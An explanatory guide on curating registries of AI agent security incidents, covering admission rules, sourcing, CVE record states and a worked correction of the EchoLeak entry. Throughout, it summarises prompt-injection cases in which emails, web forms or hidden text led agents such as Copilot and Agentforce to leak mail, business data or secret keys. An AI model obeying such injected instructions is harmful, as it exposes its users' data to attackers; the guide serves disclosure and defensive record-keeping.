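The security company Enkrypt AI runs the Agent Incident Registry, which gives each event involving an AI agent a permanent number. The registry isn't meant for jailbreaks that lead to no further action. According to its *Submit an incident* page, a record needs "at least one source actually retrieved during curation" and a word-for-word quotation that confirms the event. The source can be a vendor's advisory, a researcher's write-up, a court filing or a news report. The registry marks entries with only secondary sources as medium confidence. Its curators quarantine anything they can't verify and leave it out of the totals.

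Three broader collections are the AI Incident Database, the vulnerability database AVID, and MITRE ATLAS, which publishes case studies of attacks. Longpre and colleagues compared their submission forms. The AI Incident Database takes incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities, has seven required fields and allows anonymous reports. AVID takes vulnerabilities and hazards and has six required fields. The ATLAS form takes incidents of all kinds and has 15 required fields. They found a route to public disclosure at the first two, but not through the ATLAS form. Editors may require more information than the form does before they publish. Someone could complete a form for a flaw the vendor doesn't know about, so finders should still report to the vendor first.

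OWASP (2025) compiled its round-up of AI exploits for the second quarter of 2025 from "online sources and direct reports to the project" and included both documented exploits and research. OWASP (2026) describes its round-up for the first quarter of 2026 as not exhaustive. For the second quarter, OWASP selected six cases. Its third-quarter edition gives CVE references "where available", so a case can appear without a CVE identifier.

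Volunteers maintain other lists on GitHub. In *Awesome AI Agent Attacks*, the contributor webpro255 promises that every entry has a date, a named company or product, the impact, the cause, links to sources, and a "CVE where applicable". The much larger *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* describes all of its more than 7,000 entries as publicly disclosed. By contrast, *Contributing to Awesome AI Agent Failures* invites people to "document real-world failures you've encountered", so a contributor's own experience can be enough.

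### How a source helps readers and editors

A primary source lets readers correct an entry. The webpro255 list's entry for Comment and Control links four press reports but not Guan's own write-up, and it gives Google's bounty as undisclosed, although the amount is public. The same list has two versions of a finding about 428 services that pass requests between users and AI models. According to the main entry, at least one service drained cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers controlled, and a client reportedly lost $500,000 to a malicious service. A later summary combines these into one service that drained a $500,000 wallet. The main entry links the researchers' paper, so readers can check which version is right.

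Even an accurate quotation proves only that someone made the claim. Enkrypt AI describes its registry as a place to check that someone publicly reported an incident and what they said about it. If a finder misread their results, the quotation will repeat the mistake.

Sources also help editors recognise duplicates. Flowise, a tool for building agents, had a flaw that let a user get the model to write code, which the server then ran without isolating it. According to webpro255, this flaw, CVE-2026-41264, bypassed the fix for an earlier one, CVE-2026-41137. Without the two numbers, an editor could easily mistake the later report for a repeat of the first. When a case has no CVE identifier, the Agent Incident Registry's curators look for matching titles, quotations, sources and code names, then decide by hand whether it is a duplicate.

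Dates also help identify duplicates. OWASP's first-quarter round-up for 2026 runs to 11 April, and its second-quarter edition starts on 1 April. An incident from early April could appear in both, so anyone adding up the quarters should check for overlap.

A dated publication also shows who reported a flaw publicly, and when. That person may not have found it first, since someone else could be waiting for an embargo to end. Guan published his finding about six months after he reported it to Anthropic, and a list that gives only the publication date leaves out that gap. Editors should also distinguish the finder from the submitter. The registry publicly credits the submitter, who may only have sent in a link.

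Requiring a source also means the editor doesn't need to reproduce the attack. Running 20 trials for each entry in a 7,000-entry index would take 140,000 trials and require the right accounts and old software versions. Even specialists have little spare time, as participants at a CVE Program conference reported a sharp rise in vulnerability work, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). Editors therefore have to rely on checks by the finder, the vendor or the CNA.

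### When an entry could expose an unreported flaw

If editors accept only published material, their list can't be the first place to reveal a flaw. But this protects users only if whoever published the source acted responsibly. A researcher who posts a working attack without telling the vendor has still published a primary source, and an editor who links to it helps more people find the attack. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

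The editor should check whether the vendor knew about the flaw before the source came out. If the source doesn't make this clear, the editor can ask its author or the vendor. If the vendor didn't know, the editor should forward the report to them privately and leave out the link for now. If attackers are already using the flaw, the entry can still warn users without linking to the attack.

First-hand submissions can add useful cases that no company would write up, such as an agent that deleted its user's files by mistake, but they need more care. *Contributing to Awesome AI Agent Failures* encourages people to include reproduction steps where possible and to anonymise sensitive information. If the failure is an unreported security flaw, those steps also show attackers how to exploit it, and removing the victim's name doesn't reduce that risk.

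On GitHub, anyone can usually see a proposed change to a public project as soon as the contributor submits it, so an editor who rejects an entry can't undo the exposure. A list on GitHub should therefore tell contributors to report security flaws to the vendor first, and to propose an entry only once there is something public to link to. If a list instead takes submissions through a web form that goes to the editors, as the Agent Incident Registry does, they can stop an entry that discloses an unpublished flaw before it becomes public.

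### Five candidates for a list

The table compares three admission rules. The last column is an inference from the registry's published method, because its curators haven't ruled on these examples.

| Candidate | CVE required | CVE or published report | Agent Incident Registry's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw with a CVE record and an advisory | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Researcher's report without a CVE | Reject | Accept | Accept |
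| Screenshot on social media | Reject | Unclear | Probably quarantine |
| News story with an unnamed source | Reject | Accept | Probably accept at medium confidence |
| Rein Security's report on an unnamed retailer | Reject | Accept | Probably accept as a demonstration |

The later Flowise flaw is an easy case because it has an identifier, an advisory and a fixed version, 3.1.0, so users can tell whether they need to update. The record doesn't show that anyone has exploited the flaw, and an editor shouldn't imply that anyone has.

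Two findings from April 2026 show why researchers' reports without a CVE should also qualify. webpro255 describes how text typed into public web forms took over agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. The agents then searched connected business data and emailed the results to the attacker. The Microsoft flaw, ShareLeak, received CVE-2026-21520, while the Salesforce flaw, PipeLeak, received no identifier. According to the security company Capsule Security, the email route still worked on some Agentforce agents after Salesforce's repair. A list that required a CVE would include ShareLeak but omit PipeLeak, even though Salesforce's customers may have had more reason to worry.

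A screenshot that seems to show a mail assistant sending a file to a stranger is hard to judge. It may be genuine, but anyone can edit an image, and the assistant may have generated a message saying it sent a file without sending one. The post probably omits the version, the settings and the number of attempts, and the poster can delete it. The term "published report" is too vague to determine whether such a post qualifies. The editor should keep the case out of the main list and ask the poster for the missing details. The editor can add it if the vendor confirms the leak or the poster publishes a full account of the test.

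A news story with an unnamed source has usually had some editorial scrutiny, but outsiders can't question the source. A list's editor can accept such a story if the entry separates what the company confirmed from what the story alleges. In April 2026, several news outlets reported that members of a private Discord group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. webpro255's entry quotes Anthropic's confirmation that it was investigating unauthorised access through an outside vendor. The entry also explains how the group guessed the address and says the group kept its access, but Anthropic's quoted statement covers neither claim. The entry names eight news outlets, but several could have relied on the same original story rather than confirming it independently.

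### Rein Security and the unnamed retailer

A published vulnerability report may let others check very little, as Rein Security's July 2026 report on an AI shopping assistant shows. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the company's researchers found the problem on 12 March 2026 and reported it to the retailer the next day. They say a series of weaknesses, starting with an indirect prompt injection, let them run code in the systems behind the assistant through its ordinary mobile app. They also found Google Maps keys exposed in the app's traffic.

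Rein published on 16 July, 125 days after its report and about five weeks after the 90-day deadline it describes. It said the retailer still hadn't fixed the flaws, and withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons.

Based on the available account, Rein behaved responsibly towards the retailer. But without the retailer's name, other researchers can't tell which assistant to examine, and shoppers can't tell whether they use it. A journalist can't ask the retailer whether it received the report or disputes the findings. If another company later names a vulnerable shopping assistant, an editor won't know whether the two reports are about the same flaw.

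Rein ran the mobile app in an emulator, software that imitates a phone, and says it modified no production systems and saw no data beyond its own test session. It also says it ran code on the retailer's side. Both claims can be true, since code can run without changing anything, but only Rein and the retailer can check them.

Rein also had an interest in the result. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Rein intended the project to show the weakness of gateways, which inspect only what goes into a model and what comes out. Rein argues that companies should monitor what an agent does between input and output. That advice is reasonable. Rein also found that the retailer filtered its chat box more strictly than its search field, and other companies can easily check their own products for the same problem. But a company that sets out to show that one kind of defence fails has less reason to publish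 tests in which that defence worked.

Rein Security's report does not meet webpro255's standard, because it names no company or product. It probably meets the registry's standard, since a curator can retrieve it and quote the key claim. An editor can reasonably list it as "Rein Security reports a flaw at an unnamed retailer" and note that nobody else has confirmed it. The flaw shouldn't count as a confirmed vulnerability until the retailer, a coordinator or an independent researcher with access to the evidence supports the claim. Rein could arrange such a check without publishing the retailer's name.

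### What the lists leave out

Vendors influence which flaws get CVE identifiers, and some decline to assign them, so a list that requires identifiers reflects vendors' decisions as well as the flaws themselves. In webpro255's list, 13 of the 28 entries dated from 7 to 24 April 2026 include a line for CVE identifiers. A CVE requirement would have removed the other 15, including Comment and Control. This is one list over less than three weeks, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. The 15 also include a survey and OWASP's quarterly round-up, which aren't individual flaws and shouldn't count as incidents under any rule.

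A single weakness can also have several identifiers. In April 2026, OX Security reported that Anthropic's software for connecting agents to tools would run commands without checking them. Anthropic declined to change the design and said that developers were responsible for making inputs safe. webpro255 records 11 CVE identifiers for other projects that used the software. People could correctly count 11 flaws by counting identifiers or one by counting designs, and comparisons between vendors depend heavily on which method they use.

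Accepting published reports reduces vendors' influence but gives more to security companies, which have their own commercial interests. Lists should still accept these companies' reports, because they do much of the testing and often publish details that others can check. But lists should state who did the research and what they sell, then judge the evidence. The same applies to whoever runs the list. Enkrypt AI sorts entries with its own risk categories and asks people to contact it before they reuse the dataset, although it offers exports and plans an open licence. Outsiders could more easily check its decisions if that licence were already in place.

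The number of entries about a product also depends on how many people look for flaws in it. Suppose two assistants each have ten serious flaws, and researchers publish eight flaws in the popular assistant but only one in the obscure one. The list then makes the popular assistant look eight times worse. The Agent Incident Registry warns that its "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". It also doesn't provide the number of agents in use, so readers can't calculate a rate from the registry alone.

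Companies may not publish their own incidents, or even notice them. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, which webpro255 summarises, found that 65% of 418 organisations had experienced at least one security incident involving AI agents in the previous year. That would be about 270 organisations, far more than a short list of notable cases could cover. The figure is self-reported, and some organisations may have counted minor events. Incidents can also go unnoticed. In the ShareLeak and PipeLeak attacks, for example, the employee whose agent sent the data saw no sign of it.

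For these reasons, a low count doesn't mean a risk is small. In August 2026, OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models for the third edition in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds*. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed and the edition drew on thousands of incidents. Expert judgement can make up for missing reports, but it can also repeat what experts already believe. A company should therefore still test an agent that has no entries.

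### Four ways to improve the rule

The simplest change is to accept published reports as well as CVE records, which allows findings such as PipeLeak into a list. To keep out vague screenshots, the editor needs to define what counts as a report. A sensible minimum would be an identifiable author or publisher, a date, a description of what happened and enough detail about the product for someone else to investigate. Rein's report would fail the last condition, so a list could exclude it or put it in a separate category.

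Grading evidence preserves more information than accepting or rejecting each case. The grade should describe how well the sources support the claim and stay separate from the severity of the consequences. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* combines several factors into one score, giving the Novee findings 7.5 out of 10. Exploitability, which has a weight of 15%, gets only 5 because researchers had published working demonstrations but nobody had established that attackers were using them. If attackers began using the flaws and the company raised exploitability to 10, the total would rise by only 0.75, assuming it is a weighted average, so a reader who sees only the total could miss the most urgent change.

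Keeping an unverified case like the screenshot in a separate list is more useful than giving it a low grade in the main list, because people who count entries often ignore the grades. A separate list also preserves the lead in case better evidence appears. The editor should record why the case is on hold and what would settle it. Otherwise, holding a case becomes a way to reject it without explanation. If the post contains a working attack on an unfixed product, the public version of that record should leave out the link.

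Finally, editors can separate demonstrations from real harm. The Agent Incident Registry uses four classes for how an event came to light: an attack or misuse in the wild, a safety failure without an attacker, a disclosed vulnerability, or a research demonstration. A separate field records whether a real party suffered harm because of an agent. This field is necessary because the class doesn't settle whether anyone was harmed. For example, the attacks on Sysdig's Langflow honeypots were genuine but had no real victims, while a careless researcher who interrupts a live service can harm its users.

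A small volunteer list should probably accept a CVE record or a report that meets the minimum standard, and add one field for who confirmed it and another for whether anyone was harmed. Volunteers can fill these in without inventing a score. A larger registry can add grades and a quarantine, since its paid curators can review them when new evidence arrives.

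## Choosing, checking and citing the source for an entry

An entry can meet a list's admission rule and still contain errors, because the source that gets a case accepted rarely supports everything the editor writes about it. For example, an entry might say, "EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a severity of 9.3, caused more than 160 incidents before Microsoft fixed it." A reader who follows the entry's link and finds the severity score there may assume that the same page supports the incident count.

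An editor can catch this before publication by taking these steps in order:

1. Split the entry into separate claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. For each claim, work out who was in a position to know it.
3. Open the document in which that person or organisation put the claim on record, and find the sentence that supports it. If there isn't one, remove the claim or hold it back.
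4. Write down the document's author, title, identifier, date and version, and the day of reading.
5. Keep an archived copy.
6. Where good sources disagree, give both versions and name who holds each.
7. Check the entry again when the CVE record or the advisory changes.

The identifier matters in step 4 because titles repeat. Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak has the same title as its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which was released on 7 May 2026 and covers CVE-2026-26129. A third Microsoft advisory with that title, released on 4 June 2026, covers CVE-2026-42824. An editor who searches by title could easily cite the wrong one. The May advisory also has a version number and a revision history, so an editor who noted "version 1" can later tell whether Microsoft has changed the text.

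### Which document suits which claim

| Claim | Best source | What that source leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaw this is | CVE record | Whether anyone independent has confirmed it |
| Affected versions and the fix | Vendor's advisory | Whether a reworded attack still works |
| How the attack worked, and when the finder reported it | Finder's report | Whether anyone else used the attack |
| Who suffered harm, and how much | Victim's incident report or a court filing | Whether the other side accepts the account |

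Vendors and victims have an interest in the case, as do the security companies that report flaws. A vendor may prefer to describe a repair as complete. A victim's incident report may leave out embarrassing details, and a claim in a lawsuit is one party's allegation until a court rules on it. Each party is still the best source on its own part in the events, so the entry should use its account for that part and attribute it.

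Severity scores and exploitation forecasts can't substitute for evidence of harm. CVSS rates what an attacker could do with a flaw, so a flaw that nobody has ever exploited can score 9.3. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A 7% forecast doesn't mean that attackers reached 7% of users, and they may not have reached any.

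### What the state of a CVE record means

A CVE record is always in one of three states, which NVD's *Vulnerability Status* explains using the CVE Program's definitions. The DISPUTED tag in the last row is a label on a published record.

| State or tag | Meaning | What the editor should do |
|---|---|---|
| RESERVED | A CNA or researcher has set the number aside, but the details aren't public | Cite another source for the flaw and check back |
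| PUBLISHED | A CNA has filled in the record and released it | Use it to identify the flaw |
| REJECTED | Nobody should use the number any more | Read the reason, then replace or remove the number |
| DISPUTED (tag) | Someone challenges whether the flaw is a vulnerability | Keep the entry and explain the challenge |

A CVE record can be marked PUBLISHED without an outsider having verified the flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), the edition before the current one, advised CNAs to accept a supplier's own finding that its product is vulnerable. If a CNA couldn't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it was to lean towards assigning an identifier. This is sensible for a naming system, because people need a common label even for a doubtful flaw, but it makes the label weak evidence that the flaw is real.

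A CNA may reject a record even when the flaw is real, because the record duplicates another or because the CNA has merged two records into one. The entry then needs only the surviving number. If the CNA decided that no vulnerability existed, the editor has to reconsider the entry. The 2025 rules required CNAs to explain why they rejected a published record, so the editor can usually find the reason.

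According to NVD, a vendor or another authoritative party can trigger the DISPUTED tag. We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags* says the tag can be temporary or indefinite. An editor can't settle the dispute by finding a patch, because a patch for a bug doesn't prove the bug was a vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*.

Few CVE records are rejected after publication. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* found that CNAs made about 96% of their rejections in 2025 before publication and rejected only 85 records afterwards. Of the published records that were disputed, 18 were rejected and about 85% stayed on the CVE list with the disputed tag. Deleting every disputed entry from a reference list would therefore mostly remove entries whose CVE records remain published.

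### Checking EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw that let an outsider send an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data from a user's mail, files or chats, without the user clicking on anything. A community list attributes more than 160 incidents and about $200 million in impact to the flaw. The list cites several sources, including the paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

The paper contains neither figure. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft had no evidence of attacks in the wild, and call the case "a coordinated disclosure that prevented harm". They couldn't have counted victims themselves, because they worked only from already public material and didn't reproduce the attack. Their title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because businesses were using the product at the time, though a hurried editor might take the phrase to mean that there were real victims.

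Microsoft's advisory doesn't support the figures either. The vulnerability site exploitDog reproduces the advisory's text in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which lists "Exploited" as "No". Microsoft adds that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that users don't need to do anything, and that it published the CVE record for transparency. An entry should link to Microsoft's page, because a copy may miss later revisions.

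The finder's report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), comes from Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security. Ravia writes that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. He describes what attackers could have stolen, but gives no count of incidents and no financial loss.

None of the three documents supports either figure, and all three suggest that no customer was attacked. The figures also look odd because they imply an average loss of about $1.25 million per incident ($200 million divided by 160), and losses that large would probably have left some trace, such as a lawsuit or a company's notice to its customers. The list cites other pages too, including Checkmarx's *EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) Show us That AI Security is Challenging*, so an editor should read every cited page and ask the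 list's maintainers where the figures came from before saying that they have no source. The correction needn't wait for an answer, because a security company that neither found the flaw nor runs Copilot could only have learned the number of victims from someone else.

The evidence that nobody exploited EchoLeak is good but comes mostly from Microsoft. Ravia repeats Microsoft's assurance, and Reddy and Gujral rely on a news article that quotes Microsoft. The attack left users with no clear sign of a leak, so few people outside Microsoft could have noticed one. GCVE's copy of the full record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a CISA assessment dated 14 June 2025 that lists exploitation as "none", but that field doesn't show whether CISA had any evidence of its own. The entry should therefore say "Microsoft reported no exploitation" rather than the slightly stronger "nobody exploited it".

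### Dates, credit and scores

The dates also need care. The record gives 9 April 2025 as the day Microsoft reserved the CVE number, which a reader could mistake for the day Microsoft learned of the flaw. Aim found and reported the flaw in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Ravia's report is dated 31 May 2025, but SiliconANGLE described it as "out today" on 11 June, the same day as the advisory. The earlier date may be when Aim finished the text, so the editor should give 11 June as the publication date.

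Reddy and Gujral, citing Aim Labs, say the fix came in May. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) gives the same month and credits a person called Es7evam and one other finder. The entry can safely say that Aim reported the flaw, but an editor should check the acknowledgements in Microsoft's advisory before calling Aim the only finder.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and NVD scored it 7.5. Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over the network with little difficulty, without an account or any help from the user. Microsoft also judged that the attack affected systems beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data, but NVD accepted neither point. The effect on other systems accounts for most of the gap, since adding it alone to NVD's assessment gives 8.6. Both scores follow correctly from their assumptions, so the entry should give both and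 name who assigned each.

The corrected entry could look like this:

| Field | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711. Record published; checked November 2026 | GCVE |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hosted service with no version number | GCVE |
| Flaw | An outsider's email could make Copilot leak a user's data without a click | Ravia |
| Reported | January 2025, by Aim Security | SiliconANGLE |
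| Fixed | May 2025, on Microsoft's servers | Reddy and Gujral |
| Published | 11 June 2025 | Microsoft's advisory, copied by exploitDog |
| Action for users | None | Microsoft's advisory, copied by exploitDog |
| Severity | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | GCVE |
| Harm | Microsoft reported no exploitation. No documented victims or losses | Microsoft's advisory, copied by exploitDog; Ravia |
| Correction | November 2026: removed "more than 160 incidents" and "about $200 million", which the cited paper does not contain | |

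The last row should stay in the entry. Other people may already have copied the old figures, and a visible correction lets them find out why the figures changed. If the maintainers later produce a source, the editor can restore the figures and cite it.

### Archiving and later changes

The CVE Program advises CNAs to plan for the long-term availability of the pages they cite, for example by submitting them to the Internet Archive. Editors of lists have the same problem, and they need archived copies even when links still work, because versions of a report can differ. The finder's report on EchoLeak is on the sites of both Aim Security and Cato Networks, where Aim's researchers now work. Ravia's version on Cato's site states that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, while Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the version on Aim's own site, states that organisations could set Copilot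 to ignore external emails. An editor who repeated either claim would need a dated copy to show which version the entry relied on.

The CVE record has changed too. yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which tracks its history, shows that a link to the finder's report was added in August 2025. In February 2026, the weakness class changed from CWE-77, command injection, to CWE-74, a broader injection class. Neither is CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, and the one-sentence description calls the flaw "Ai command injection". A researcher who counted prompt injections by searching for CWE-1427 or the phrase "prompt injection" would miss one of the best-known examples. The record reflects the word choices of Microsoft, which made the product, assigned the number and wrote the description.

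A change to the weakness class might affect how a list categorises EchoLeak, but not its account of what happened. An editor should look for changes to the record's state, the affected products, the fix or the evidence of exploitation, and can ignore most others. CNAs may leave an old record alone if an update isn't worthwhile, so an unchanged record can still be out of date. NVD marks its entry for EchoLeak "Modified", which means the record changed after NVD analysed it and NVD's additions may need amending. NVD doesn't routinely review such entries.

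### Machine-written summaries and circular citation

Many websites add text written by a language model to CVE records. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2026) labels its analysis and remedy as AI-generated. The remedy tells readers to apply Microsoft's security updates for EchoLeak, although Microsoft's advisory says users don't need to do anything. The model probably produced this advice because it would suit most flaws. A summary like this can help an editor find the advisory, but the entry should cite the advisory.

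Editors who use a model to draft their own entries run the same risk. The Agent Incident Registry tells contributors that "nothing is written from memory". That is a good rule for models too, and an editor can apply it by asking the model to quote the supporting sentence from the source beside every number and date.

Human-made estimates can mislead in a similar way. A page by the security company Aviatrix gives EchoLeak an "estimated loss" of $500,000 and seven days of downtime, and discusses how the company's products would likely have limited the damage. Without a named victim, the figure can only describe a hypothetical breach. A list that dropped the word "estimated" would report a loss that nobody is known to have suffered.

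Once a figure is in a list, it can look better supported than it is. For example, a blogger might copy the $200 million from the list, and a language model might repeat it from the blog. If a later editor of the list adds both pages as further sources, the entry has three references for a number that nobody established. This is called circular citation. An editor can detect it by tracing the figure back from each page to someone who could have known it. If the trail leads back to the list instead, the claim has no source.

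Pages that repeat each other can also make a true claim look better supported than it is. Dissent (2025), in *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts*, reported that Microsoft patched EchoLeak before disclosure and had no evidence of exploitation. The post is an excerpt from an article by another journalist, Rashmi Ramesh, who attributes the statement to Microsoft. An editor who cited the post, the original article and the advisory would have three links that all rely on Microsoft's account.

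### Linking to a page that contains a working attack

Ravia's report includes the instructions in the email, the link formats that got past Microsoft's filter and the addresses used to send data out. Reddy and Gujral's paper repeats much of this. Microsoft has blocked this attack in Copilot, but Ravia warns that other assistants may share the design flaw, so these details could still help someone attack a different product.

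For most claims in the EchoLeak entry, the editor can link to a safer source. The editor can cite the advisory for the fix and the lack of exploitation, the CVE record for the identity and the scores, and SiliconANGLE for the January date. For the method, the entry can name the finder's report by author, title and date without linking to it. The paper's page on its publisher's site has an abstract and a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. Reddy and Gujral name the techniques in the abstract but don't give the working text, so that page is a better link than the full paper.

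For an old flaw in a single product with a confirmed fix, there are good reasons to link directly to the finder's report. Omitting the link makes the entry harder to check and protects very little, because the CVE record has linked to the report since August 2025 and anyone can find it with a search engine. The case for citing the advisory instead is much stronger when the attack still works somewhere, or when the list would bring many new readers to an obscure page. If no safe page supports the claim and the product has no fix, the editor should name the report and keep the archived copy private, because a public archive would preserve the attack even after the report's author removed it.

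### Exercise: a finding without a CVE

Aonan Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot Agent has no reported CVE identifier. Suppose a contributor proposes this entry: "Hackers used hidden text to steal keys through GitHub Copilot. GitHub refused to fix it."

The first sentence claims that attackers used the method on real victims, but Guan's write-up describes a researcher's test. His report can support how the attack worked and when he published it. The second sentence needs GitHub's own statement, which wasn't a refusal. A better entry would be:

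"Aonan Guan reported on 15 April 2026 that hidden text in a request assigned to GitHub's Copilot Agent could make the agent post secret keys. GitHub paid him $500, called the problem a known architectural limitation and said it was looking for further restrictions. No CVE identifier had been reported as of November 2026. There are no known victims."

If GitHub's words are public only because Guan quoted them, the entry should attribute them to GitHub as quoted by Guan. The date beside the missing identifier is there so that a later editor knows to search again, since a CNA could still assign one.

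### Exercise: accounts that disagree on a date and a score

An editor finds two recent pages on EchoLeak. Miller wrote in *Microsoft Addresses Critical EchoLeak Vulnerability in M365 Copilot AI* on 16 June 2026 that Microsoft had "recently addressed" the flaw. Rescana's *CVE-2025-32711 Zero-Click EchoLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the patch to May 2026. Other accounts date it to May 2025. The editor also finds a severity score of 9.3 on one page and 7.5 on another.

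In its advisory of 11 June 2025, Microsoft wrote that it had already fully mitigated the flaw, so the repair can't date from 2026. The advisory doesn't give the month of the repair, so the entry still has to rely on Reddy and Gujral for that. The two Copilot advisories with the same title from May and June 2026 might explain the confusion, but neither Miller nor Rescana mentions them in connection with those dates, so the editor should leave that guess out of the entry.

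The advisory lists Microsoft's rating as 9.3, so a page that gives 7.5 as Microsoft's rating is wrong. The 7.5 is NVD's rating, and the entry should keep both numbers.
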